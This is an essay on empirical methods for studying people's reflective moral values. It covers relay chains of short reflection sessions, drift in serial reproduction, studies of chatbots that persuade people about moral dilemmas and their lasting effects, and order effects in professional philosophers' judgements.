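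Some evidence suggests that the organisers did not steer the convention heavily. The members chose their themes and changed the procedure when they disliked it. The convention was also slightly less favourable to assisted dying than the public, and we might expect the opposite if the organisers had successfully pushed for approval. This comparison is weak without the members' initial views, and steering could have affected the conditions for access rather than whether members approved of assisted dying. But the final report left those conditions fairly open. According to *Five lessons from the College of Guarantors of the French Citizens' Convention*, an account by the people appointed to protect the integrity of the process, the report set out 19 possible models of access and recorded where people who broadly agreed still differed.

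### Finding one person's view in a group's conclusion

A member of the French convention had much better conditions for reflection than someone answering a survey alone. She could question a doctor, hear from an opponent she had come to respect, and notice that her favourite rule would exclude patients she wanted to help. Yudkowsky's proposal, in which people grow up further together, requires something like this. But her final vote reflects four months with one sequence of speakers and one set of companions, and she cannot tell us how she would have voted if these had been different.

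Researchers could estimate how much the company matters by running many groups at once. Suppose they randomly divide several hundred people, half of whom support assisted dying, into groups of 12. Even before anyone speaks, some groups will contain more supporters than others. The typical difference from 50% is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 12) = 0.14, or 14 percentage points

If this spread grows to 25 points after discussion, then in groups that happened to start with more supporters, or more persuasive ones, those supporters are probably swaying the other members. The end point would then depend partly on who happened to be in the group, which is a form of path dependence. If the spread stays near 14 points while many individuals change their answers, the changes probably depend less on which group people were in. The shared briefing could still have caused them, so different organisers would need to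 brief some of the groups. Researchers could also test whether people who had not taken part find a group's conclusions convincing.

Even with all this, the results would only describe how groups tend to move. To learn about one member, a researcher would have to ask her privately for her view and her reasons before the first session, after the last, and again months later. If she still held her new view a year after leaving the group, and could answer objections that nobody in the group had raised, it would be reasonable to think the view had become her own.

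## Passing one session's conclusions to the next

The French convention needed the same people to keep meeting for four months. Chaining builds a long stretch of reflection out of short sessions by starting each one from a written record of the last. The record contains the conclusions so far, the reasons for them and any open doubts. The next session may involve the same person or someone new.

Suppose Nadia spends an hour considering whether to take her father, who has dementia, into her home. She writes a page concluding that she should, because he did the same for his own mother and would be miserable among strangers. She adds that she doesn't know whether her marriage would survive it. A week later, someone reads her page, looks for mistakes, works on the open doubt and writes a new page for the next session. After ten sessions, the question has had ten hours of thought, in sittings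 of no more than an hour.

If Nadia does all ten sessions, she can tell when she has misread her own notes, but she may defend the first page because she wrote it. New people taking over the later sessions have no such loyalty and may see what she missed, but the final page may then express nobody's view. The page is evidence about Nadia's idealized values only if she would accept the changes the others made, so researchers would have to show it to her and ask.

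### Christiano's simulated person

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) describes a goal for an AI that depends on a long reflection nobody has carried out. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for telling an AI how to find out what it should value, instead of listing the values. In Christiano's version, a simulated person works in a favourable environment with unlimited computing power, and the AI adopts whatever that person finally decides on. Christiano did not think this was an adequate way to control AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. In a later discussion, *What is paul-boxing?*, he calls the method "explicit" extrapolation because it is based on what a person would actually do in good conditions.

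In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that someone shut in a box for decades to answer a moral question might become mentally ill or answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would probably first create a pleasant place to work and a community of colleagues, perhaps copies of herself. The reader answered that these early choices could influence all the later ones. Another reader doubted that one person could set up such a community while keeping her own values from drifting.

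*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the proposal leaves extrapolation to simulated people without explaining how they would do it. This is a serious gap in a plan for AI but less of a problem for an experiment, because researchers can watch people reflect without knowing in advance how reflection works. Like the proposal, chaining relies on the end result of a real process of reflection, but it divides that process into sessions that living people can manage.

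### Forty programming problems, ten minutes at a time

Ought, a non-profit research lab, tested whether people could solve difficult problems in very short turns. Buck Shlegeris had suggested the game after reading Christiano's later work on making AI systems more capable. From September to November 2018, programmers tackled puzzles from the website Project Euler, which require mathematical insight and working code. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each player had ten minutes to work in a code editor and a shared document for notes. The next player, who had seen none of the earlier work, then took over both.

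In *Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020), 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four. The relay spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, solved or not, while a player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve one, which suggests that the handovers made the work less efficient. But the players spread themselves unevenly across the problems, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans did not run a proper comparison with solo work, and they conclude only that relay is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) adds that some players could not have solved these problems alone either.

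The longest chain had 41 players. One line of their code mishandled the first digit of each number, and the bug was still there when the last player finished. The program was too large and complex for anyone to find the mistake easily in ten minutes.

Long notes also caused trouble. One player recalled opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading took the whole turn. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a task that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

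Ought found that players needed several attempts before they stopped rushing to find the answer and started preparing the problem for the next person. They seemed to do better when they simplified the notes, wrote tests for parts of the solution and listed which tasks were ready to start. On the problem Prize Strings, players quickly built on one another's work and got the right answer. In related experiments called Mosaic, people split reading-comprehension questions into smaller questions for others to answer. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way.

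Ought knew which chains had failed because Project Euler checks answers automatically. No such check exists for Nadia's question. Suppose her first page says that her father refuses to live in a care home, when he said he would rather not. Nine later sessions could reason carefully from this mistake, and the chain would look like a success.

Some checks are still possible. Someone can ring her father, and each writer can read the next page and say whether it represents her reasons fairly. It is much harder to check how heavily a later writer should weigh gratitude to a parent against the risk to a marriage. That judgement also makes a poor self-contained task, because it may depend on everything else about the family.

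### How much survives ten handovers

Even careful writers leave things out. Suppose Nadia's first page lists 20 considerations, and each has a 90% chance of surviving any one handover. The chance that a particular consideration survives ten handovers is:

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35

On average, about seven of the 20 considerations would reach the end. If her conclusion depends on three of them, and writers drop each one independently, the chance that all three survive is 0.35³, or about 4%. For one consideration to have a 90% chance of surviving ten handovers, each handover would have to preserve it about 99% of the time.

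Later participants may also think of a missing consideration themselves. If they have a 10% chance of doing so in each session, about 55% of the original considerations would be present after ten handovers. But people will rediscover the obvious ones most easily, so the chain would tend to lose whatever makes Nadia's case different from anyone else's. A stranger will soon think of the strain on her marriage, but he has no way to rediscover a promise she made to her father years ago.

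Later writers should drop some considerations. If her father turns out to love his day centre, a later writer is right to drop the claim that he would be miserable among strangers. Researchers could distinguish deliberate removals from forgetting by asking writers to list everything they removed and why. Researchers could also pass on all the earlier pages, but by the tenth session the reader would be in the same position as the programmer with the ten-page document.

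### Drift towards what readers already expect

Psychologists have studied what happens to content passed along a chain of people since at least the 1930s. In serial reproduction, one person reads something and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932) describes chains that began with "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story. Two young men hunting seals meet a war party. One joins it, is wounded, realises that his companions are ghosts and dies the next morning after something black comes out of his mouth.

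After ten retellings in one of Bartlett's chains, the ghosts and the black thing had disappeared, leaving an ordinary battle. The other man's reason for staying behind had also changed. In the original, he says that he might be killed and that his relatives don't know where he has gone. By the end, he has an old mother who depends on him. A writer summarising Nadia's reasons could likewise replace an odd but sincere reason with a more familiar one.

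Bartlett's participants worked from memory, whereas people in a moral chain would have the page in front of them. But drift does not require a long story or a bad memory. Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky (2007) taught people how the lengths of two bars were related, then used each person's guesses as the lesson for the next. Some chains began with a curved relationship, some with a random one, and some with one bar shrinking as the other grew. After nine learners, nearly all the chains had reached the same simple rule, that the longer one bar is, the longer the other is.

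Griffiths and Kalish showed mathematically why this can happen. Suppose that before reading anything, people think there is a 70% chance that Nadia should take her father in. Each page points towards its writer's conclusion 90% of the time, and towards the opposite one 10% of the time because of poor wording. By Bayes' rule, someone who reads a page pointing to "no" should still give "yes" a probability of:

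(0.7 × 0.1) ÷ (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.21

After a page pointing to "yes", the probability is 0.95. If readers adopt each conclusion as often as they think it is correct, the chance that the current writer favours "yes" changes as follows:

| Handovers | Chain that began with "yes" | Chain that began with "no" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 88% | 28% |
| 5 | 72% | 65% |
| 10 | 70% | 70% |

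After ten handovers, the first page no longer affects the result, and the chain reproduces what readers expected before they read anything. Someone who saw both chains end with the same conclusions might mistake this for agreement reached through reflection.

This result would change if readers always adopted the more likely conclusion. They would then follow every page here, and the accidents of wording would pull both chains towards 50%. More importantly, the example assumes that nobody learns anything new. If someone in the third session visits a care home and records what she saw, later readers have evidence that the first readers lacked. Real chains could therefore do better than the calculation suggests if people investigate as well as summarise.

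An experiment on risk comes closer to moral judgement than the one with bars. Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier (2015) had chains of ten people pass along information about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial agent. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and differed more between chains, because people adjusted them to fit what they already thought. People passed on their views of the risk better than the facts. People passing on a moral conclusion might likewise keep the verdict long after losing the reasons for it.

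Good explanations can also do harm. Goldhaber and Evans discuss an experiment in which people passed on strategies for using a tool. When people also tried to pass on a theory of why a strategy worked, the next person could do worse, perhaps because the theory discouraged experimentation. Someone who reads Nadia's reasons first may never ask whether her brother could take their father instead. Researchers could reduce this risk by having everyone write down their own view before reading the page.

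### One record, many chains

To find out how much the route matters, researchers could copy Nadia's first page and start 20 separate chains from it, with new people assigned at random. After ten sessions they would have 20 final pages. Comparing the last writers' conclusions wouldn't be enough, because 20 people will disagree about a hard question anyway. Instead, the researchers could give each final page to ten fresh readers, ask whether Nadia should take her father in, and calculate:

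path dependence = disagreement between readers of different final pages − disagreement between readers of the same final page

Suppose ten of the final pages lead 80% of their readers to say "yes", while the other ten lead only 20% to say so. Two readers of the same page disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, while two readers of different pages disagree about 51% of the time, a difference of 19 percentage points. All 20 chains started from the same page, so the difference must come from what happened along the way, such as which objection came up first or who wrote the third page. If every final page led half its readers to say "yes", both rates of disagreement would be 50%.

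The researchers would also need a control group whose sessions restart without the record. These participants would get the same hour and the basic facts of Nadia's case, but no one else's conclusions or reasons. In the Bayes' rule example, 70% of them would say "yes", the same figure that the chains drift towards. So if readers of the final pages also say "yes" about 70% of the time, the chains may only have reproduced people's expectations.

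If instead only 40% of those readers say "yes", something has probably built up in the record. It could be a good argument that few people would find in an hour, or a persuasive mistake. Researchers could start another 20 chains from a page that reaches the opposite conclusion. If these also end near 40%, the result does not depend on Nadia's first page, though a mistake that most people find tempting could still explain it. An expert on dementia care could check the facts, and Nadia could say whether she finds the new reasons convincing.

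Large differences between chains would not necessarily mean that most of them had gone wrong, because Nadia's values may not settle the question. *On the limits of idealized values* argues that people can choose how much authority to give the results of different processes. If so, she might reasonably treat several of the final pages as advice.

The first 20 chains and an equally large control group would need about 400 hours of sessions, more than eight times what Ought's players spent, and the readers' time would add to that. Nadia couldn't do the branches herself, because she would remember the first when she started the second. Copies of Christiano's simulated person could each take a different branch, which would make the test much cleaner.

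### Chains on moral questions in 2025 and 2026

A brief search of 2025 and 2026 papers on language models found no chain of this kind on a moral question. The search did not cover experiments with people, some of which may have used one.

The nearest work tests whether a model's moral judgements stay consistent. *The Moral Consistency Pipeline* (2025) notes that ethical tests generally judge isolated answers, and proposes repeated testing to measure how a model's moral positions drift. In *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), a dilemma begins with a simple conflict, such as one between care and honesty in returning a wallet, then gets harder as the researchers add financial ruin, coercion or a threat to survival. A model that changes its answer may be responding sensibly to the higher stakes, so the change does not show what would happen if the model kept thinking about the same case. *Pseudo-Deliberation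 in Language Models* (2026) cites a paper by Liu, Liu and Shen on how disturbances in values spread between models that work together. This is closer to passing conclusions between sessions, because one model's output can affect the next.

Language models would make the branching design easy to run. Researchers could give the same page to thousands of fresh copies, none of which would remember another branch. The results would reflect the models' predictions rather than Nadia's values, but they could help researchers choose a format for the record before asking people for 400 hours. For example, researchers could plant 20 considerations in the first page and count how many remain after ten handovers using free-form summaries or a fixed checklist.

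## Conversations with AI and a check two weeks later

A language model can also take part in a real person's reflection by arguing with them. The chatbot in the month-long chats about values was only meant to be good company. In two studies from April 2026, chatbots argued for a moral position, and the researchers checked participants' views again two weeks later.

### Twenty dilemmas with a chatbot that takes sides

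In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on the language model GPT-4o. One argued from deontological principles, which are rules that hold even when breaking them would do more good. The other argued from utilitarian principles, which judge an act by its consequences for everyone's well-being.

In the first wave, participants answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each discussed the same 20 dilemmas with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, and gave a final judgement after each discussion. They averaged about two and a half exchanges per dilemma. Two weeks later, they answered the dilemmas alone again. Of the 160 people recruited, 34 missed a wave and the researchers excluded two more, which left 124.

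The researchers could not just count how often people accepted a harmful act, because people accept harm for different reasons. In ten of the dilemmas, the harm does enough good to be justified by its consequences, but it still breaks a moral rule. In the other ten, a similar harm does too little good, so it is wrong by either standard. Suppose Omar and Lena each reject only three harms in the first set, but in the second set Omar rejects nine and Lena rejects four. Omar seems to care about results, while Lena may just not mind harm very much.

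Process dissociation, which Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, uses both sets to separate the two inclinations:

utilitarian inclination *U* = share rejected when both approaches oppose the harm − share rejected when they conflict

deontological inclination *D* = share rejected when they conflict ÷ (1 − *U*)

The method assumes that consequences decide a share *U* of a person's answers. *D* is how often the person rejects harm in the rest. Omar's *U* is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and his *D* is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. Lena's *U* is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, and her *D* is 0.3 ÷ 0.9 = 0.33. Omar scores higher on both inclinations, although he and Lena gave the same answers to the conflict dilemmas. Someone who always follows consequences has a *U* of 1, so calculating *D* would mean dividing by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to exclude one such participant.

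Each chatbot moved people towards its own principles and had little effect on the other inclination. The average scores below are rescaled, so only the differences between them matter:

| Chatbot argued from | Inclination | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rules | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequences | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
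| Consequences | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by *d* = 0.90 in deontological inclination and *d* = 0.98 in utilitarian inclination, where *d* is the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.90 means that a random person from the rules group has a higher deontological score than a random person from the other group about 74% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ. With a *d* of 0.53, this falls to about 65%.

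The effect shrank, but much of it lasted. Lyu and colleagues suggest that utilitarian shifts last better than deontological ones, because only the deontological score fell significantly in the last two weeks. The deontological score fell by 0.23 and the utilitarian score by 0.16. That difference is small, and the researchers would need to test it to show that one kind of shift lasts better.

### Eight minor wrongs and two directions

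*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, by Yue Teng and colleagues, is about everyday misconduct rather than life and death. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people rated how immoral eight events were, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. In another, a father requires his son to become an airline pilot like him. After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the event again. Four of the conversations were about the event, and four were about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the 53 people rated all eight events again.

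When discussing an event, the chatbot pushed for leniency if the person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Among the 26 people with data for both directions, the average rating in the strict condition rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 at the two-week follow-up. Among all 47 people, the average rating in the lenient condition fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 at follow-up. Both changes from the first rating were still significant at follow-up.

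Teng and colleagues say that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, based on effect sizes, which rose from 0.83 to 1.05 for leniency in the full sample. But the ratings just after the conversation and at follow-up did not differ significantly in either direction. Between these two ratings, the average fell by 0.17 points both in the lenient condition and for events followed by a neutral chat, so there is no reason to attribute the further drop in the lenient condition to the chatbot.

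Another problem is that the chatbot tried to lower high ratings and raise low ones, and noise also tends to make unusually high ratings fall and unusually low ones rise the next time. Teng and colleagues therefore looked separately at control events that had first received a high or a low rating. Their ratings did not change significantly during the five minutes of neutral chat, so noise is a poor explanation for the immediate effect.

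Over the next two weeks, however, ratings of the high-rated control events fell significantly, while ratings in the lenient condition did not. This narrowed the gap between the two conditions, so less of the lenient shift can be attributed to the chatbot at the follow-up than right after the conversation. Teng and colleagues nevertheless take the results as evidence that the persuasion lasted.

The neutral chats also don't show what an ordinary discussion of the same event would have done. After five minutes of thought, someone who judged the manager harshly may see his side, and someone who judged him leniently may notice the colleague who deserved the promotion. Both ratings would then move towards the middle without any persuasion. The study chose the direction of persuasion by coin toss only when the first rating was exactly 5. Doing so for every event would have dealt with both problems.

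### Why lasting is not enough

Lyu and colleagues assigned their chatbots at random, so their study shows more clearly that the chatbot caused the difference. Suppose Leila leaves the study more inclined to stick to rules, and still is two weeks later. The other chatbot would probably have made her more inclined to weigh consequences, and that change would probably have lasted too.

Reflection may not have a single end point, so the two groups could have reflected their way towards opposite views. A researcher who counted every lasting change as reflective would have to say that they did. But the chatbot alone determined which way each group moved, which looks like outside influence. Leila also heard only one side's arguments.

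It is still worth measuring whether an effect persists. If it does, it is less likely that participants were only being agreeable during the conversation. An effect that vanished within two weeks would be even weaker evidence about what people would value in the long run. Following people for months after they talk to a single assistant will show how long its influence lasts, but waiting longer doesn't make up for the arguments that the assistant left out.

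### Internalised or remembered?

Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants "internalized the arguments". In psychology, a person has internalised a view when she has made it her own and would act on it when nobody is watching. The participants did answer alone at the end, which supports this conclusion, but they were answering the same 20 dilemmas for the third time and had discussed each one with the chatbot.

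Leila might have remembered deciding against pushing someone into danger, and given the same answer to be consistent or to save effort. If she did this with most of the dilemmas, her scores would look like a lasting change in her moral outlook, even though she had only remembered her earlier answers. Lyu and colleagues chose a two-week gap partly to reduce memory effects, and it probably did, but people can remember a striking story about life and death for longer than that, especially after discussing it.

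Their second experiment gives some evidence against this reading. The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to talk to one of the two chatbots or to answer the dilemmas unaided. Compared with the unaided group, people who talked to the rules chatbot had higher deontological scores (*d* = 0.77) and lower utilitarian scores (*d* = −0.75). All three groups then rated 11 policies that their local government might introduce, none of which the chatbots had been built to discuss. Higher deontological scores in the rules group were associated with less willingness to vote for each policy. The consequences chatbot had no comparable effect.

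This would be surprising if participants had only memorised answers to particular dilemmas. But there was no follow-up, so the experiment shows only that the influence can spread immediately, not that it lasts. The researchers estimated the effect on voting indirectly, by combining the chatbot's effect on the scores with the scores' association with the policy ratings. If something else made people both more attached to rules and less keen on the policies, the estimate would be too large.

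The list of policies raises a further doubt, because few moral outlooks oppose everything on it. It included full freedom of choice on abortion, a ban on most private gun ownership, and the use of torture in interrogating terrorists. Lyu and colleagues had predicted the result because every policy was described as new, and they expected people who worry about breaking moral rules to prefer not to act. If that explanation is right, the rules group might also have opposed repealing the same policies had they already existed. Researchers could test this by describing each policy as a proposed law to half the participants and as an existing law to the other half. A person who would reject both the law and its repeal has probably become warier of change, and might not endorse that wariness if someone pointed it out.

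Teng's study contains a similar check, because participants also rated how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved. Someone who has come to see the manager's favouritism as less wrong might be expected to want a milder punishment. But punishment ratings did not fall significantly when the chatbot argued for leniency, and when it argued for strictness, they rose significantly only at follow-up. Teng and colleagues point out that blame and punishment are different judgements, and that their chatbot targeted only blame. That may be right, but an internalised change should also show up in related judgements.

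### A shift that was gone by the next task

A study from September 2026 found a much briefer effect. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing three real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, someone has to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner is happy. After each dilemma, participants completed a different third of the Schwartz values questionnaire used in the study of month-long chats.

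Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. For the second, 150 people discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers told the chatbots to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values.

Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a chatbot still gave more weight to their own interests relative to their ties and duties to others, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51). Most of this difference came from self-enhancement values, such as achievement and power. Their concern for others hardly fell in absolute terms. After the third dilemma, the difference was close to zero, between −0.06 and 0.08. About a third of this narrowing came from the readers, who were also drifting toward their own interests.

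The single session had a median length of 29 minutes, so the shift disappeared within minutes, while the shifts in the other two studies were still there after two weeks. The chatbots in those studies were built to persuade, which may explain the contrast. It may also be that Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new questionnaire items each time, so participants had no earlier answers to repeat. They also measured general priorities, which people may return to their usual order once a new problem reminds them of other things they care about. The studies differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right, but the possibility that participants repeat earlier answers is a good reason to include new dilemmas in any follow-up.

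Even a brief shift matters if someone makes a decision or researchers record her values while it lasts. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring priorities before a conversation, independently of the chatbot, or again after a delay. They also found that participants' opinions of the chatbots did not predict who had shifted, so a person's trust in an assistant is a poor guide to how much it has influenced her.

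### Reasons or the adviser's word

Leila may have adopted the chatbot's view because she found its reasons convincing, or because she simply trusted it, which philosophers call deference. Deferring to a physicist about the phases of matter can be sensible, but a moral view adopted through deference is poor evidence of what Leila would value after thinking for herself. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments from the University of Kent designed to distinguish the two. They used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then learns that he could get $300 online.

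In the first experiment, 189 people read AI-written advice about six such dilemmas. Some thought ChatGPT had written it, and others thought a man with a PhD in philosophy had. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the advice attributed to him was no more persuasive. In the second experiment, 490 people first put their own questions to an "AdviceAI" that gave either useful or absurd answers. For example, it recommended daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant to a participant who asked about lazy teammates. People who had seen absurd answers trusted the AI much less, but its later advice about the dilemma influenced them about as much as it influenced everyone else.

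These results suggest that people were responding to the advice itself rather than the adviser's reputation. The third experiment tested whether the reasons mattered. All 663 participants read a recommendation to choose the selfish option, such as selling the laptop online. For one group the recommendation came with sensible reasons, for another it came with only a restatement of the dilemma, and for the third it came with ridiculous reasons, including one about the feelings of laptops.

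The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards it on a 100-point scale, and sensible reasons did not do significantly better. The ridiculous reasons moved people about 7 points away from the recommendation. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice that seems good enough and look at the reasons only closely enough to catch obvious nonsense.

The evidence for deference is weaker than this suggests. The group that read sensible reasons and the group that read none moved 8.4 points on average. Since the groups were about the same size, the first must have moved roughly 10 points and the second 7. The experiment was too small to show whether that difference is real. The main reason to sell the laptop online is the extra $100, and the text without reasons mentioned both prices, so participants who read it may have thought of that argument themselves. A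 dilemma with a less obvious argument on the selfish side would be a better test.

The experiment still casts doubt on what people say about their own thinking. Participants who read sensible reasons were more likely than those who read none to say that the reasons made them rethink their answer, although their judgements did not move significantly further. None of the three experiments included a follow-up, so they cannot show whether a view adopted for its reasons lasts longer than one adopted on trust.

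Adding a third chatbot to Lyu's study could help show whether participants took in the rules chatbot's reasons. The new chatbot would state the same verdicts but decline to explain them. If it produced the same shift two weeks later, the arguments would have contributed little. If its effect faded while the rules chatbot's lasted, that would be some evidence that participants had taken in the reasons.

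### Putting opposed assistants to the test

A researcher who wants to use AI to help people reflect over several sessions needs to know how far their conclusions depend on the assistant. One way to find out is to let everyone talk to both of Lyu's chatbots, in random order, and to compare them with people who think about the same dilemmas alone:

| Week | Rules-first group | Consequences-first group | Unaided group |
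|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Answers alone | Answers alone | Answers alone |
| 1 | Talks to the rules assistant | Talks to the consequences assistant | Thinks for the same time |
| 3 | Talks to the consequences assistant | Talks to the rules assistant | Thinks for the same time |
| 5 | Answers old and new dilemmas alone | Answers old and new dilemmas alone | Answers old and new dilemmas alone |
| 12 | Answers again, then learns how the study worked | Answers again, then learns how the study worked | Answers again, then learns how the study worked |

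Two comparisons would then be useful:

dependence on order = difference between the averages of the two assisted groups

shared shift = average of both assisted groups − average of the unaided group

Suppose people rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they support breaking a promise to one patient to help several others. After week 1, the rules-first group averages 40, the consequences-first group 60 and the unaided group 50. By week 5, the rules-first group averages 53 and the consequences-first group 57, while the unaided group is still at 50. The gap between the assisted groups has shrunk from 20 points to 4, so the order of the assistants now makes little difference to the group averages. If the rules-first group were instead at 60 and the consequences-first group at 40, people would be following whichever assistant they had heard last, and more sessions might just keep moving them back and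 forth.

In the first case, the assisted groups have also moved 5 points above the unaided one. They may have learned something by hearing both sides. But two assistants that argue for opposite principles can still share a bias, especially if they run on the same model. In Rahman's study, chatbots from three companies moved people's priorities in the same direction, even though this wasn't the aim. Comparison with the unaided group would reveal a shared shift but not explain it. To look for an explanation, researchers could give a fourth group the best arguments on each side in a text written by people.

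The unaided group must spend as long on the dilemmas as the other groups. None of the three studies with chatbot conversations fully managed this. Lyu's unaided participants only had to answer, Teng's control chats were about other subjects, and Rahman's readers finished the second dilemma nearly four minutes sooner than the people who chatted.

The study would also have to be much larger than Lyu's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.25, about half the smaller gap that remained after two weeks in that study, researchers would need about 250 people per group. If 21% dropped out, as in Lyu's study, they would have to recruit almost 320 per group. With only 60 per group, they might miss a real effect of order.

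### Telling people what happened and asking again

Participants should know before they start that an assistant will argue for one side. Telling them is respectful and lets them look for what the assistant leaves out, but it may not protect them. Rahman and colleagues describe earlier research in which warnings did not reduce the influence of a biased writing assistant. Teng and colleagues concluded that their participants were unaware of the persuasion because the participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since people can notice that someone is arguing with them and still like that person.

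Disclosure is also useful at the end. In week 12, after Leila has given her last answers alone, a researcher could show her how her views changed, tell her that her first assistant was chosen at random, and let her reread the strongest arguments from both assistants. The researcher could then ask whether she accepts the change, and why. If she says she had just got used to the first assistant's way of talking, the change was outside influence and she may want to undo it. If she can say which consideration convinced her and apply it to a dilemma she hasn't seen, the change is more likely to be reflective.

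A "yes" alone from her would mean much less. The Kent participants' reports of rethinking were a poor guide to how far they had moved, and people like to think that they hold their views for good reasons. Lyu's study shows why researchers should also compare the groups' answers. Suppose the study had asked participants, who each talked to only one chatbot, whether they endorsed their shift, and 80% of each group had said yes. Most people would then have approved of moving in whichever direction random assignment had pushed them. Endorsement is better evidence when it comes from people who have heard both sides and when the two groups endorse similar conclusions.

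## Moral philosophers compared with other people

In all the designs so far, researchers have to wait for participants to reflect. They can avoid the wait by studying people who have already done so. A professor who has taught ethics for twenty years has spent thousands of hours on moral arguments and heard objections from colleagues and students. If long reflection makes moral judgements steadier, irrelevant details should affect her judgements less than those of someone who has never studied ethics.

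The comparison comes from a dispute among philosophers, who often test moral theories against their reactions to imaginary cases. Experiments had shown that irrelevant details can alter ordinary people's reactions. Some philosophers replied that professionals' reactions are more reliable, just as mathematicians' hunches about infinity are more reliable than laypeople's. Philosophers call this reply the expertise defence. According to Rini's *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, both sides agree that only experiments can settle whether it is right.

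### Which case comes first

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with academics from other fields and people outside universities. They recruited most of the philosophers by asking heads of department to forward an email. Ninety-one of the philosophers had a PhD and named ethics as a specialism or an area of competence.

Participants read pairs of cases and rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. In the best-known pair, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people. In Switch, a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, a bystander stops it by pushing a heavy man in front of it, which kills him.

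People can disagree about whether pushing is worse than switching, but the answer shouldn't depend on which case they read first. In every group, though, participants were more likely to rate the two acts equally if they had read Push first:

| Group | Rated equally, Switch first | Rated equally, Push first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
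| All philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% |

People who read Push first tend to condemn it, notice that Switch resembles it, and then condemn Switch too. People who read Switch first tend to approve of it but still refuse to push the man. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) describes this pattern more generally, arguing that order changes people's judgment of an act only if they normally accept that act and have just rejected another.

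This is an order effect, a change in a judgement caused by which case a person saw first. Random wavering like that in the kidney studies can't explain it, because wavering should affect both columns about equally. The philosophers' shift of 19 percentage points was at least as large as the other groups' shifts of 15 and 16. The ethicists' shift was 25 points, but the sample included only 91 of them, so the true figure could easily be 10 or 40.

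Schwitzgebel and Cushman found similar effects with other pairs of scenarios. One was about moral luck, the question of whether a drunk driver who hits a girl is more to blame than one who hits a tree. Another compared snatching a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer him your own.

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood objected that participants may learn something from the first case. A student who has just rejected Push may notice for the first time that Switch also kills someone who was in no danger, and judge it more harshly for that reason. That change would be reflective, though very quick. This explanation is less plausible for an ethicist who has known both cases for years.

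### Twice as long to answer

In their next study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave philosophers a better chance to resist bias. They questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. About nine in ten in each group had a PhD. The philosophers included 104 professors who specialised in ethics and another 167 who considered it an area of competence.

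The researchers told a random half of the participants to think about arguments for and against each act, and about how they would respond to a different version or description of the case. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds after reading a case before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds compared with 49 on the first boxcar case.

Everyone rated Switch and one other case, either Push or Drop. In Drop, a lever drops a person into the path of the boxcar. On the rating scale, 4 means neither good nor bad, and higher scores are worse. Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a fairly large effect of order (*d* = 0.62). The effect was smaller for Drop (*d* = 0.31) and Push (*d* = 0.18).

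The instructions to reflect changed people's judgements but did not reduce the order effect. Of those who received the instructions, 39% rated the two acts equally, compared with 54% of the others. Reflection may have helped people see a real difference between the acts, or the request to consider different versions may have led them to think there was one.

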